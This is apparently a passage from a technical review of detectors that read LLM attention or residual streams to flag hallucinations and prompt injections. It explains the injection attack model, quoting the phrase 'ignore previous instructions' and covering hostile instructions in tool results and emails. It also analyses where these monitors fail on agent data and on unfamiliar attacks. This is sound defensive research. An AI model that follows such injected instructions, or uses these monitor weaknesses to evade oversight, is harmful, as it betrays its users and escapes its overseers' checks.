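SinkProbe had the highest average in 23 of the 28 pairings. If the seven methods were equally good, each would come first in about four, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the advantage is small. The largest gain is 0.041, in the first row, and the others are all below 0.02. In 15 of the 23 wins, the gain is smaller than the standard deviation of SinkProbe's own score, although the differences between methods may vary less than the scores do because all methods used the same splits. Averaged over all pairings, SinkProbe beats both the lookback ratio and topological divergence by about 0.012.

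Tuning may account for part of this. Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of $k$, the number of sink scores to keep from each head, and reported the best result for each pairing. The lookback ratio and topological divergence have no such setting, so each had only one result per pairing.

The spread is widest on TruthfulQA because the dataset is small. Llama 3.2 3B gave 763 usable answers, and only 200 of them were correct. The best version of SinkProbe on this dataset kept 50 scores from each of the model's 672 heads, so it had 33,600 features but only about 610 answers to fit them on.

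SinkProbe's largest loss, on UMWP with Llama 3.2 3B, is well outside the spread. It lost to a probe on each head's log-determinant, which depends only on the attention that tokens give themselves. Another method uses the same self-attention weights but keeps only the largest, and it scored only 0.704. The useful information may therefore lie in the smallest weights, which dominate the log-determinant but tend to be left out when a method keeps only the largest. SinkProbe beat the log-determinant on UMWP with the other three models, so this isn't a general weakness on unanswerable problems.

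### Which sinks the probe uses

To find out which features matter, Binkowski and colleagues retrained the probe on the ten largest sink scores from each head, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. Depending on the dataset, the probe retained between 38 and 228 of 6,720 features in Llama 3.2 3B, and between 82 and 510 of 12,800 in Mistral Nemo. The retained features, roughly 1% to 4% of the total, came mostly from the middle and last layers.

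A few hundred features are evidently enough, but the rest may still be useful. When several features contain the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. SHAP, another measure of importance, distributed importance over more features, although its top-ranked features largely overlapped with the probe's.

The top sink score, which usually belongs to the opening token, is by itself a strong signal for detecting hallucinations. It is useful even though that token's value vector is tiny, because the attention weight on the token shows how far the head was switched off.

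Detection improves noticeably as $k$ rises from 2 to 5, so the lower-ranked sinks also help. Many of these sinks are delimiters in the answer. They may have larger value vectors than the opening token and so change the head's output directly.

Binkowski and colleagues also say that the probe relies more on sinks with large value vectors. They compared the length of the attention output in hallucinated and correct answers, at the tokens that mattered to the probe's predictions. In Llama 3.2 3B, on GSM8K and NQ-Open, these lengths differed most in the same middle layers where the probe had its largest weights. This evidence is indirect, because the length of an attention output can change while every value vector stays the same.

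The implicit gate alone can produce such a change. If the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors has length 2, the output has length 0.2 when the weight on the opening token is 0.90 and 0.4 when it is 0.80. The output doubles because the gate opened, even though no sink had a large value vector. Measuring the sink tokens' value vectors would distinguish between the two explanations. Binkowski and colleagues note that the pattern fails in some layers and does not establish a cause.

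The term "sink" also becomes less accurate at high values of $k$. SinkProbe did best with a $k$ of 50 or 100 in 22 of the 28 pairings, although much smaller values did almost as well. A short question and its answer may have little more than 100 tokens, so with a $k$ of 100 the probe's input is something like a sorted list of the attention every token received.

### Truth, length or difficulty

Binkowski and colleagues interpret high sink scores as a sign that the model has stopped using its input and is relying on patterns learned in training. If so, higher sink scores should generally accompany hallucination. But a probe with hundreds of weights can perform well even if they don't, because its weights can be positive for some sink scores and negative for others. The analysis by layer sums the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't show which are positive and which are negative.

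It is also unclear whether the disruption in attention comes "right before a model hallucinates", as Binkowski and colleagues write in a summary for general readers on the website of ICML, the conference that published the paper. SinkProbe can't show this timing, because each sink score is an average over the whole text, including whatever follows the error. The paper itself claims only a correlation.

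#### Answer length

The SinkProbe experiments do not control for text length. The paper describes its features as independent of length, but only the number of features is. Their values change as attention spreads over more tokens. At $k=100$, a text of 80 tokens has only 80 sink scores, and if a program fills the 20 empty places with zeros, a classifier can infer the text's length from them.

Answer length alone is a strong baseline on the same kinds of question. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested it as a detector on three of the datasets used to test SinkProbe. With Llama 3.1 8B, which both papers used, length reached an AUROC of 0.69 on NQ-Open, 0.69 on SQuAD and 0.64 on TriviaQA, while SinkProbe reached 0.79, 0.80 and 0.88. The two papers used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is rough, but sink scores probably contain information beyond length, most clearly on TriviaQA.

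Answer length can also bias the labels used to evaluate detectors. Many papers have labeled an answer wrong when its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, falls below a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold, whether or not they were correct. These labels therefore inflate the scores of detectors that track length. Eigenscore, which is computed from hidden states and correlates with answer length at 0.89 in Mistral-7B, scored 0.873 on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with labels from a model judge. SinkProbe avoids this particular error by using a judge to label answers.

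Two papers on other detectors show how to control for length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, trained one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the model's confidence, the type of question and the stratum of the case. The AUROCs were 0.843 and 0.858, so the other three features added only 0.015. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by length and tested its detector within each. The AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four groups, but it was 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, of which there were only 31. Either test would be easy to run on SinkProbe.

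#### Hard questions and familiar datasets

A detector can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose a model answers an obscure question ten times and gets it right six times. A detector that measures only the question's difficulty gives all ten answers about the same score. Its AUROC within that question is 0.5, meaning it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, even if it reaches 0.8 on a dataset that mixes easy and hard questions. It could still help decide when to look something up.

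SinkProbe may work partly by recognising difficult questions. Its averages include the attention between prompt tokens, which the model computes before it writes any of the answer. On UMWP, a probe that only recognised unanswerable problems might do well, if those are the problems on which models most often go wrong. The results can't separate difficulty from error because each model gave only one answer per question. Collecting several answers to each question would make that possible.

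Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested each SinkProbe classifier on a single dataset, so it can't score well just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. It may still rely on cues found only in that dataset, and they did not test any classifier on a dataset other than its own. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes surface artifacts as pervasive in popular hallucination datasets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that other internal-state detectors failed when moved between datasets, even when both consisted of similar questions. The paper attributes this to the detectors having learned cues specific to a task or dataset.

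Results from speech models are more encouraging. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, trained logistic regressions on measures such as the share of attention that goes to the audio. For transcription, the detectors still worked on recordings from outside the training domain, and they transferred better when they used about 100 attention heads instead of all of them. A classifier with fewer features has fewer accidental cues to learn, which would also be a reason to keep SinkProbe small. But the speech detectors had to be trained separately for each task, and how well they worked depended on the model.

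### When sinks mislead a detector

The best case for treating sinks as noise comes from vision-language models, which read images as well as text. These models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. When a model describes a photograph and mentions a table, a detector can check how much attention goes from the word "table" to the image. SVAR, an earlier method, adds up this attention over all patches in the middle layers. A high total suggests that the object is in the image.

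In *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks make this total unreliable. Suppose the model gives 0.20 of its attention to a block of neighbouring patches for a real object, and 0.05 to the rest of the image. For an invented object, it gives 0.25 to a single patch in an empty corner and 0.05 to the rest. The totals are 0.25 and 0.30, so the invented object looks better supported.

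Their own score uses the position of the attention. In each layer, they average the attention over all heads, keep the strongest 10% of patches and join neighbouring ones into regions. They discard very small regions as probable sinks. With $m$ for the attention in the remaining regions and $\hat H$ for the entropy of the attention outside the strongest 10%, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

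$$\text{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H.$$

A high value means attention is scattered, which they take as a sign of hallucination. If $\hat H$ is 0.9 for both objects in the example, the real one scores $0.80\times0.9=0.72$, while the invented one scores 0.90 because its corner patch is too small to count as a region.

The full detector combines this score with a measure of how closely the word's hidden state resembles the best-matching image patches. On descriptions of photographs, it reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94 in three models, compared with 0.75, 0.68 and 0.87 for SVAR. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, it scored 0.75 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, while SVAR scored 0.37, worse than guessing.

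The advantage looks much smaller in the paper's supplement, where Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on SVAR's features and then added their own. With SVAR's features alone, the classifier reached 0.85, 0.88 and 0.86 on the three models, far above SVAR's main results for two of them. Adding the attention score raised these figures by 0.01 to 0.04, and adding both new measures raised them by 0.02 to 0.04. Patch-level analysis still helps, but a weak version of SVAR probably accounts for much of the difference in the main comparison.

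The experiments also don't isolate sinks as the cause. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with individual attention maps, but their score combines discarding small regions with measuring concentration and entropy. A direct test would remove only the sink patches from SVAR's total and measure how much SVAR improves.

*SAGE* (2026) treats sink tokens in vision-language models as warnings of hallucination, and checks the model's use of the image when it produces one. It reports that 88.4% of hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a sink token. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common sinks are. If every tenth token were a sink, half of all tokens would fall within that range by chance, and if every sixth token were a sink, all non-sink tokens would.

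These findings are compatible with SinkProbe's. SVAR adds the weight on a sink to the weights on meaningful patches, and the two can't be separated afterwards. SinkProbe keeps the largest scores from each head separate, so its classifier can learn to use each one differently. Sinks add noise to a score meant to measure how much a model used its evidence, but their weights may still help predict errors.

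### Monitoring a model without labelled examples

SinkProbe needs labelled answers from every model it monitors. LEMON, the detector that averaged 0.69 on unseen models, was designed to avoid this requirement. The main obstacle is that heads in different models don't match. The correlation of 0.04 between the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B came from a single token. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison on 104 tokens that both models had hallucinated, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

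Different models do seem to have similar heads in different positions. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues paired heads by their average lookback ratio before training, the lookback probe's AUROC on unseen models rose from 0.515 to 0.571. LEMON doesn't require pairing. It treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. The better of its two versions applies the same small neural network to every head and averages the results, so the order of the heads doesn't matter.

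LEMON prepares attention maps in a way that makes sinks prominent. It discards weights below 0.1 and merges all prompt tokens into one. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the first token, the other prompt tokens share at most 0.10, so usually only the sink weight survives from that head's attention to the prompt. After the merge, LEMON can't distinguish this weight from a weight of 0.90 on a relevant name in the prompt. No experiment removes the first token, so how much LEMON depends on sinks is unknown.

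The experiments cover 16 models, from 135 million to 13 billion parameters, and six datasets. The largest gain, 14 AUROC points, comes from a test on ten models and two datasets that LEMON was not trained on. LEMON averaged 0.677, compared with 0.538 for the only baseline, the raw probability of each token. The tests are small, with 53 to 100 examples per model. Raw probability scored 0.363 on one model, far below chance, and excluding that model reduces the gap to 11 points.

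LEMON also reads token probabilities, so this gain doesn't belong to attention alone. Bar-Shalom and colleagues separated the two signals in their other test, which trains on five models and tests on a sixth:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities, no training | 0.598 |
| Trained detector, probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON, attention and probabilities | 0.694 |

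The full monitor beats raw probabilities by 0.096. About half of that gain, 0.047, comes from training a detector on the probabilities, which lets it take the surrounding text into account. Adding attention contributes the other 0.049. Attention alone is only 0.011 better than the detector trained on probabilities, but combining the two works better than using either alone, so they evidently contain different information. Nobody ran this comparison on the ten new models, so attention's share of the 14 points is unknown.

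The labels may also affect the results. Humans labelled the answers of three of the six models in that test, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled those of the other three. LEMON averaged 0.73 on the models with human labels and 0.66 on the rest. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 90 of the machine-labelled answers, they found that Qwen had often marked supported statements as hallucinations, especially in question answering. Such errors could lower a good detector's score, although the three models Qwen labelled may simply be harder to monitor.

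LEMON also detects jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. Using only the prompt, it averaged 0.65 in predicting whether an attack would succeed, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of attention to the system's instructions. The test shows that LEMON transfers to new models, but not whether it transfers to new kinds of attack, because every attack ended in the same string of characters.

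LEMON scores an answer while the model is writing it, so a developer can use it to stop generation early. In one test with Llama-2-13B, a threshold that let through 90% of the text reduced the hallucination rate by more than 43%. With only ten labelled examples for the new model, a classifier on LEMON's features beat the simpler attention features of a lookback-ratio probe by 0.022 AUROC, but with more examples the two did about equally well.

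## Attention as a signal of prompt injection, compared with residual-stream probes

Prompt injection looks like an easier target for attention-based monitoring than hallucination, because a developer knows which part of the input holds the instruction the model should follow and which part holds data it should only read. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to define the attack. An application gives a model an instruction $I_t$ for task $t$, together with data $D$. The attacker adds an instruction $I_j$ for a different task to the data, usually after a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and the application performs task $j$ instead of task $t$.

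A prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile instruction, and indirect when the instruction arrives in an email, a web page or a tool's output, where the user may never see it. Indirect injections matter most for agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results. Leading models have become much harder to attack, but *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as largely unsolved.

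An instruction in the data isn't always an attack. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". This advice is an instruction, but it serves the user's task, so a monitor that reacts to any instruction will flag it by mistake.

### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues looked at the last token of the prompt because the first output token depends on it most directly. In some heads, this token attends strongly to the trusted instruction when the data is clean. When the data contains an injection, much of that attention moves to the injected instruction. They call this shift the distraction effect, and their detector, Attention Tracker, measures it in three steps.

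First, it selects the heads that show the effect. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences to serve as clean data, and the trusted instruction was "Say" followed by a random word. For the attacked versions, Hung and colleagues appended a command to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they added up the attention from the last token to the instruction,

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{l,h},$$

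where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight on token $i$. They kept a head if

$$(\mu_N-k\sigma_N)-(\mu_A+k\sigma_A)>0.$$

Here $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of this sum on clean data, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are those on attacked data, and $k$ is 4. Suppose that on clean data a head puts an average of 0.60 of its attention on the instruction, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that under attack the average is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference is $0.48-0.36=0.12$, so the head qualifies. If the standard deviation under attack were 0.08, the difference would be −0.04 and the head would not qualify.

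This rule keeps only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly three out of 1,024. On deepset, a dataset of single messages, those heads reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. With $k=5$, only about one head remained and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

Second, the detector averages the attention to the instruction over the selected heads $H_i$. The result is the focus score:

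$$\text{FS}=\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H_i}\text{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

In the third step, Hung and colleagues' method flags the input if the focus score is below a threshold. They describe the method as training-free, but Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that it still needs labelled clean and attacked examples to choose the heads.

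In the original tests on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC was at least 0.99 on one benchmark and between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset. Two commercial detectors, which classify the text itself, were less consistent. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first benchmark and 0.75 on deepset, while Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90.

The deepset messages come without a trusted instruction, so Hung and colleagues used "Say xxxxxx" for all of them. The public demo does the same, according to its code (johnson906, *create app*, Hugging Face). It runs the model on the message with this dummy instruction, then runs it again to answer the user if the message passes. Hung and colleagues claim that detection adds almost no computation, but that requires reading the attention while the model works on its real instruction. A score from the dummy instruction also can't show whether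 an attack displaced the real instruction.

### Which tokens the focus score leaves out

The focus score in the paper is a plain sum of attention weights. Kawasaki and Lee found that the public code computes a ratio instead:

$$\text{FS}^{l,h}=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

$A(I)$ is the attention to the instruction and $A(D)$ the attention to the data. Let $a$ be the share of attention on tokens in neither part, such as a sink, and let $p$ be the instruction's share of the rest. A stronger sink raises $a$, which lowers the plain sum $A(I) = (1-a)p$ but doesn't affect the ratio $A(I)/(A(I)+A(D)) = p$. If $p$ stays at 0.6 and $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the ratio stays at 0.6, but the plain sum falls from 0.30 to 0.12, which looks like an attack.

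The demo's code counts the opening token as part of neither the instruction nor the data. The instruction starts at the fourth token for Qwen2-1.5B, after three template tokens, and at the sixth for Llama 3. The code also excludes the label "Text:" before the data, the template tokens between the two parts, and the last few tokens of the prompt.

Qwen2's template has no special start-of-text token, so the first token is an ordinary template marker. It probably still acts as an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports that swapping the start-of-text token with the sixteenth token in Llama 2 7B barely changed the sink measure at the first position, which fell from 0.932 to 0.918. The start-of-text token was also a sink in its new position.

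This second result matters because of an error in the original code. Kawasaki and Lee found that the code adds a second start-of-text token to the prompts of some models, including Phi-3, which shifts the later tokens by one. The demo's settings for Phi-3 start the instruction at the second token, which would then be the duplicate. If the duplicate is also a sink, the score counts the attention it receives as attention to the instruction. The error is unlikely to explain the original results, because with corrected code they got the same AUROC on deepset for four of the five models, and 0.92 instead of 0.99 for Llama 3.

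Leaving the sink out of the ratio has a cost. If a head gives 0.98 of its attention to tokens outside both parts, 0.012 to the instruction and 0.008 to the data, its focus score is 0.6. Moving only 0.004 from the instruction to the data lowers the score to 0.4, which is on the other side of the demo's default threshold of 0.5. In general, moving an amount $\delta$ changes the ratio by

$$\frac{\delta}{A(I)+A(D)}.$$

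If the instruction and the data together had 0.50 of the attention, the same shift would change the score by only 0.008. If most of the 0.98 is on the opening token, the head is nearly inactive, but it still has the same weight in the average as a head that divides all its attention between the instruction and the data.

The selection rule offers some protection, because a head with such an unstable ratio would rarely pass a test that requires a margin of four standard deviations on each side. But the rule uses only short synthetic sentences. A head that attends mostly to the instruction and data in those sentences could attend mostly to a sink when the data is a long bank statement.

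The ratio also depends on the length of the data. Suppose each token of a 20-token instruction gets ten times as much attention as a data token. The ratio is then 0.91 with 20 data tokens and 0.09 with 2,000, although neither input contains an injection. Hung and colleagues found only a small decline with longer data when they tested this on Llama 3, so the selected heads evidently don't spread their attention so evenly. Their test used text like the benchmark's, which is much simpler than the records an agent reads.

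### Agents and their tool results

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on three sets of attacks against agents, using the same model families as Hung and colleagues. AgentDojo places injections in the records an agent retrieves during a task, such as bank transactions. InjecAgent covers a wider range of tools, and LLMail-Inject contains hostile emails to a simulated assistant.

They also built an alternative, AttnDA, that uses every head. It starts from the same ratios but gives each head a weight:

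$$w_h=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_N}{(1-\varepsilon)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_N^2)+\varepsilon}$$

The means and variances are now those of the head's ratio on attacked and clean training examples, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents very large weights. The detector multiplies each ratio by its weight and sums the results, so a higher total indicates that an attack is more likely. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, a head whose average ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.50 under attack, with variances that sum to 0.01, gets a weight of −10. A head whose average ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.40, with variances that sum to 0.02, gets a weight of +5. Attention Tracker could use only the first of these heads, because its rule requires attention to the instruction to fall.

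The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the detector was trained on sentences like those in the original paper, and "in-domain" means it was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, in-domain | AttnDA, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
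| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On deepset, Attention Tracker works about as well as Hung and colleagues reported, but on AgentDojo it performs close to chance. Choosing its heads on AgentDojo itself hardly helps, while AttnDA improves from 0.62 to 0.94. The attention weights therefore contain information about these injections, but Attention Tracker loses most of it through the way it chooses and uses heads.

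The weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B suggest why. After training on AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads had positive weights, meaning that their focus on the instruction rose under attack. These heads held 27.1% of the total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% after training on the other datasets. The cosine similarity between the AgentDojo weights and those from the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17. Two sets of weights learned from resampled AgentDojo data had a similarity of 0.80, so sampling noise probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

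The 41.7% figure is uncertain because it comes from one model, and about a quarter of the heads changed sign too often between resamples for their direction to be reliable. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples for training and testing combined, because they ran out of GPU memory on the longer parts of the benchmark. The individual results also look noisy. With Gemma 2 9B, Attention Tracker scored 0.83 using heads chosen on synthetic sentences and only 0.53 using heads chosen on AgentDojo. AttnDA's average of 0.94 has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62, but the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few samples.

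The other agent datasets also have weaknesses. InjecAgent has 992 attacks but only 16 clean samples, too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. LLMail-Inject has no clean emails, so Kawasaki and Lee made them by having GPT-4o mini remove the injection from each hostile one. The clean emails are shorter as a result, and a detector whose score falls with length could benefit from this even if its score did not respond to injections.

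AttnDA still transferred poorly to new kinds of data. When trained on one of the other three datasets, it had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need labelled attacks from the agent's own environment, which are hard to get before attacks happen.

A detector also needs a threshold that works on new data, and AUROC doesn't measure this. Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on eight kinds of application, from coding to shopping. It missed 49% to 95% of direct injections and raised false alarms on no more than 2% of harmless inputs. For indirect injections, it missed 1% to 49% and raised false alarms on 1% to 15%. Its miss rate for indirect injections was highest in messaging, where its false alarm rate was lowest. This suggests that the threshold was too low there and that a higher one would have caught more attacks from the same scores.

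AlignSentinel is a small neural network trained on the attention of all heads from the data tokens to the trusted instruction tokens. It separates harmful instructions from those that support the user's task. It made very few errors on its paper's own benchmark, where GPT-4o generated both the training and the test examples. On direct injections from another benchmark, the better version missed 4% to 10%, depending on the model. As with AttnDA, a classifier over many heads can find much more than an average over a few.

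### The residual-stream classifier and the cost of memory

Kawasaki and Lee compared Attention Tracker and AttnDA with a logistic regression on the residual stream, read at the final token in the last layer. When they trained and tested the regression on the same dataset, it reached 0.99 on deepset, 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.87 on InjecAgent and 0.99 on LLMail-Inject. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average fell to 0.58. In the same tests, Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and AttnDA averaged 0.79.

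They suggest two reasons. The residual stream has more coordinates than the model has heads, so the classifier has more weights to fit. It also contains more information about specific words, which may identify the attacks in one dataset but not in another. AttnDA has a similar problem when it is made more flexible. Kawasaki and Lee trained a version on AgentDojo that also learned how the heads within each layer vary together. With Qwen2-1.5B, its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on AgentDojo but dropped from 0.86 to 0.31 on LLMail-Inject.

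The comparison covers only one residual-stream probe, at the last layer, which prepares the next output token and may not be the best place to find an injection. The result still shows that a probe can do very well on familiar attacks but almost no better than guessing on unfamiliar ones.

Reading attention took more memory than reading the residual stream. At 2,048 tokens, storing the attention maps raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, while the residual-stream classifier used 2.2 GB. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the sequence length, so at 8,192 tokens the extra 7.9 GB would become about 126 GB. Reading the weights added only a few milliseconds to the running time.

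Most of this memory holds attention weights that the detectors never use. Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the last row of each map. At 2,048 tokens, the last rows for all 336 heads of Qwen2-1.5B contain about 690,000 numbers, compared with 1.4 billion in the full maps. Kawasaki and Lee mention this saving but did not implement it. It might also have let them run the parts of AgentDojo that they had to leave out.

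### Presence and influence

An injected instruction doesn't always influence the model, which may mention it in a summary and carry on with the user's task. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether detectors respond differently to such failed attacks than to successful ones, in which the model does what the attacker asked.

The experiments used two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 clean inputs in the same layout. A language model judged each response and counted 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Each AUROC below compares one group of attacks with the clean inputs.

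| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

All the detectors except Attention Tracker read the residual stream. PIShield is a linear probe at the final token, trained to distinguish injected prompts from clean ones. The exposure probe is also linear and was trained on AgentDojo to detect whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection. The role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the injected text resembles that of a system message. J-lens translates the residual stream into words and checks for ones like "fake" and "injection", with some of the readings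 taken while the model is writing its response.

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have nearly equal AUROCs across all attacks (0.794 and 0.793), but they detect different ones. Attention Tracker is much better at detecting attacks that succeed, and PIShield is much better at detecting those that fail. The same pattern appears on Gemma, although PIShield also detects successful attacks fairly well there.

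Gupta and Tembey argue that PIShield and J-lens detect that an injection is present, and that a model which clearly recognises an injection is more likely to resist it. Attention Tracker instead measures how much the last token before the response draws on the untrusted text. A model has to use information from that text to follow an injected instruction, so successful attacks should affect this measure more than failed ones. Similarly, Hung and colleagues had found that the types of attack that succeeded more often also left less attention on the trusted instruction.

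The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well. Like PIShield, it was trained to detect the presence of an injection and reads the residual stream at the end of the prompt, yet it ranks successful attacks higher. A probe's training data may matter as much as the property it is meant to detect. PIShield was trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts for each model, while the exposure probe was trained on a different benchmark.

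Other results support the distinction between an injection's presence and its success. Gupta and Tembey cite a detector called BASIS, whose score for the presence of an injection separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly. The same score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on that difference reached 0.953. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who developed the exposure probe. In 47% of 634 agent turns where the probe had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

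The successful and failed attacks in the table may also differ in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding the same kind of text to each, then replaced the originals with the versions that succeeded. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so the added text could explain some of the difference there. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks is just as large.

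Even if the association holds, a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it, so attention to the untrusted text doesn't establish influence. To test for influence, researchers would have to change the attention of the selected heads and see whether the model still follows the attack. For now, Attention Tracker's score predicts successful attacks well in one prompt layout. PIShield would be more useful to an operator who wants a record of every attempted attack.

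The detector could use only 10 of Qwen's 40 layers because the others don't produce ordinary attention maps, but those 10 still contained 19 suitable heads. An attention-based monitor has fewer layers to use in hybrid models like this one, whereas a residual-stream probe can read any layer.

### Are sinks behind the failures?

Neither Kawasaki and Lee nor Gupta and Tembey measured how much attention went to sinks, so the idea that sinks cause Attention Tracker's failures on long, structured input is only a hypothesis.

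One way sinks could interfere is if the opening token takes so much of the selected heads' attention that the ratio is calculated from the tiny amount left, as in the example with 0.012 and 0.008. Long inputs don't necessarily make this worse, since a sink's share of attention tends to shrink in longer texts.

Sinks can also occur inside the data. Tool results are full of line breaks, brackets and quotation marks, and delimiters often become sinks. Suppose a head gives 0.06 of its attention to the instruction and 0.04 to the data, for a focus score of 0.60. If another 0.10 then shifts from the opening token to a line break in a list of transactions, the score drops to 0.30. The input looks like an attack, although the head may copy almost nothing from the line break.

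Input length could also explain the low AUROC on AgentDojo, but only if it varied a lot between samples or reduced the difference between attacked and clean inputs. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change their ranking. Another possible explanation is that many of the AgentDojo injections failed. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injection as a positive case whether or not the model followed it, and Attention Tracker is much weaker on failed attacks. It still scored 0.636 and 0.691 on failed attacks against the newer models, so this may not be enough to explain the 0.57 on AgentDojo.

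Researchers could test the hypothesis by recording where the last token's attention goes in each selected head. They could group the tokens as Shilov and colleagues do in their defence against injections, into trusted text, untrusted text and template tokens. The template tokens include the opening token, which Shilov and colleagues note usually acts as a sink. A test of Attention Tracker would also need to separate the delimiters in the data from the other data tokens and measure their value vectors.

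It would also need a suitable definition of a sink. Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds a set multiple of the average over all tokens, and this multiple can be as high as 1,000. Within one head, each row of weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and no token in a text of $T$ tokens can receive more than $T$. At that threshold, a prompt with fewer than 1,000 tokens could never contain a sink. Recording the weights themselves avoids this problem.

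If the opening token is the cause, $A(I)+A(D)$ should be much smaller on AgentDojo than on deepset, and errors should be concentrated in the prompts where this sum is smallest. If delimiters are the cause, excluding those with small value vectors from the score should raise AUROC. Both comparisons should use clean and attacked inputs of equal length, and count successful and failed attacks separately. If neither prediction holds, the more likely explanation is that injections in tool results affect different heads, as AttnDA's weights already suggest.

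## How outlier dimensions distort probes on the residual stream

A probe on the residual stream doesn't use attention weights, so a head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token can't distort its results directly. The residual stream also tends to hold more usable information than the heads' outputs. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes to recognise words and their grammatical forms, and the probes were more accurate on the residual stream at nearly every depth. But the residual stream also contains the massive activations that produce attention sinks, and other coordinates with extreme values.

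A massive activation occurs at only a few tokens, so it affects only probes that read one of those tokens, whereas an outlier dimension that is large on most tokens affects every probe. One example is coordinate 667 of XLNet, a 2019 language model. It averages 180 in the final layer, while the other coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

### Cosine similarity and averages

Researchers often compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and the rest of each vector has length 10. If the remaining parts are perpendicular, only the shared coordinate contributes to the dot product, and

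$$\cos=\frac{100\times100}{100^2+10^2}\approx0.99.$$

Without the shared coordinate, the similarity would be 0. If the remaining parts of the two vectors pointed in opposite directions, the similarity would fall to −1 without the shared coordinate but would still be 0.98 with it. When the shared coordinate is included, the other coordinates can only move the similarity between 0.98 and 1.

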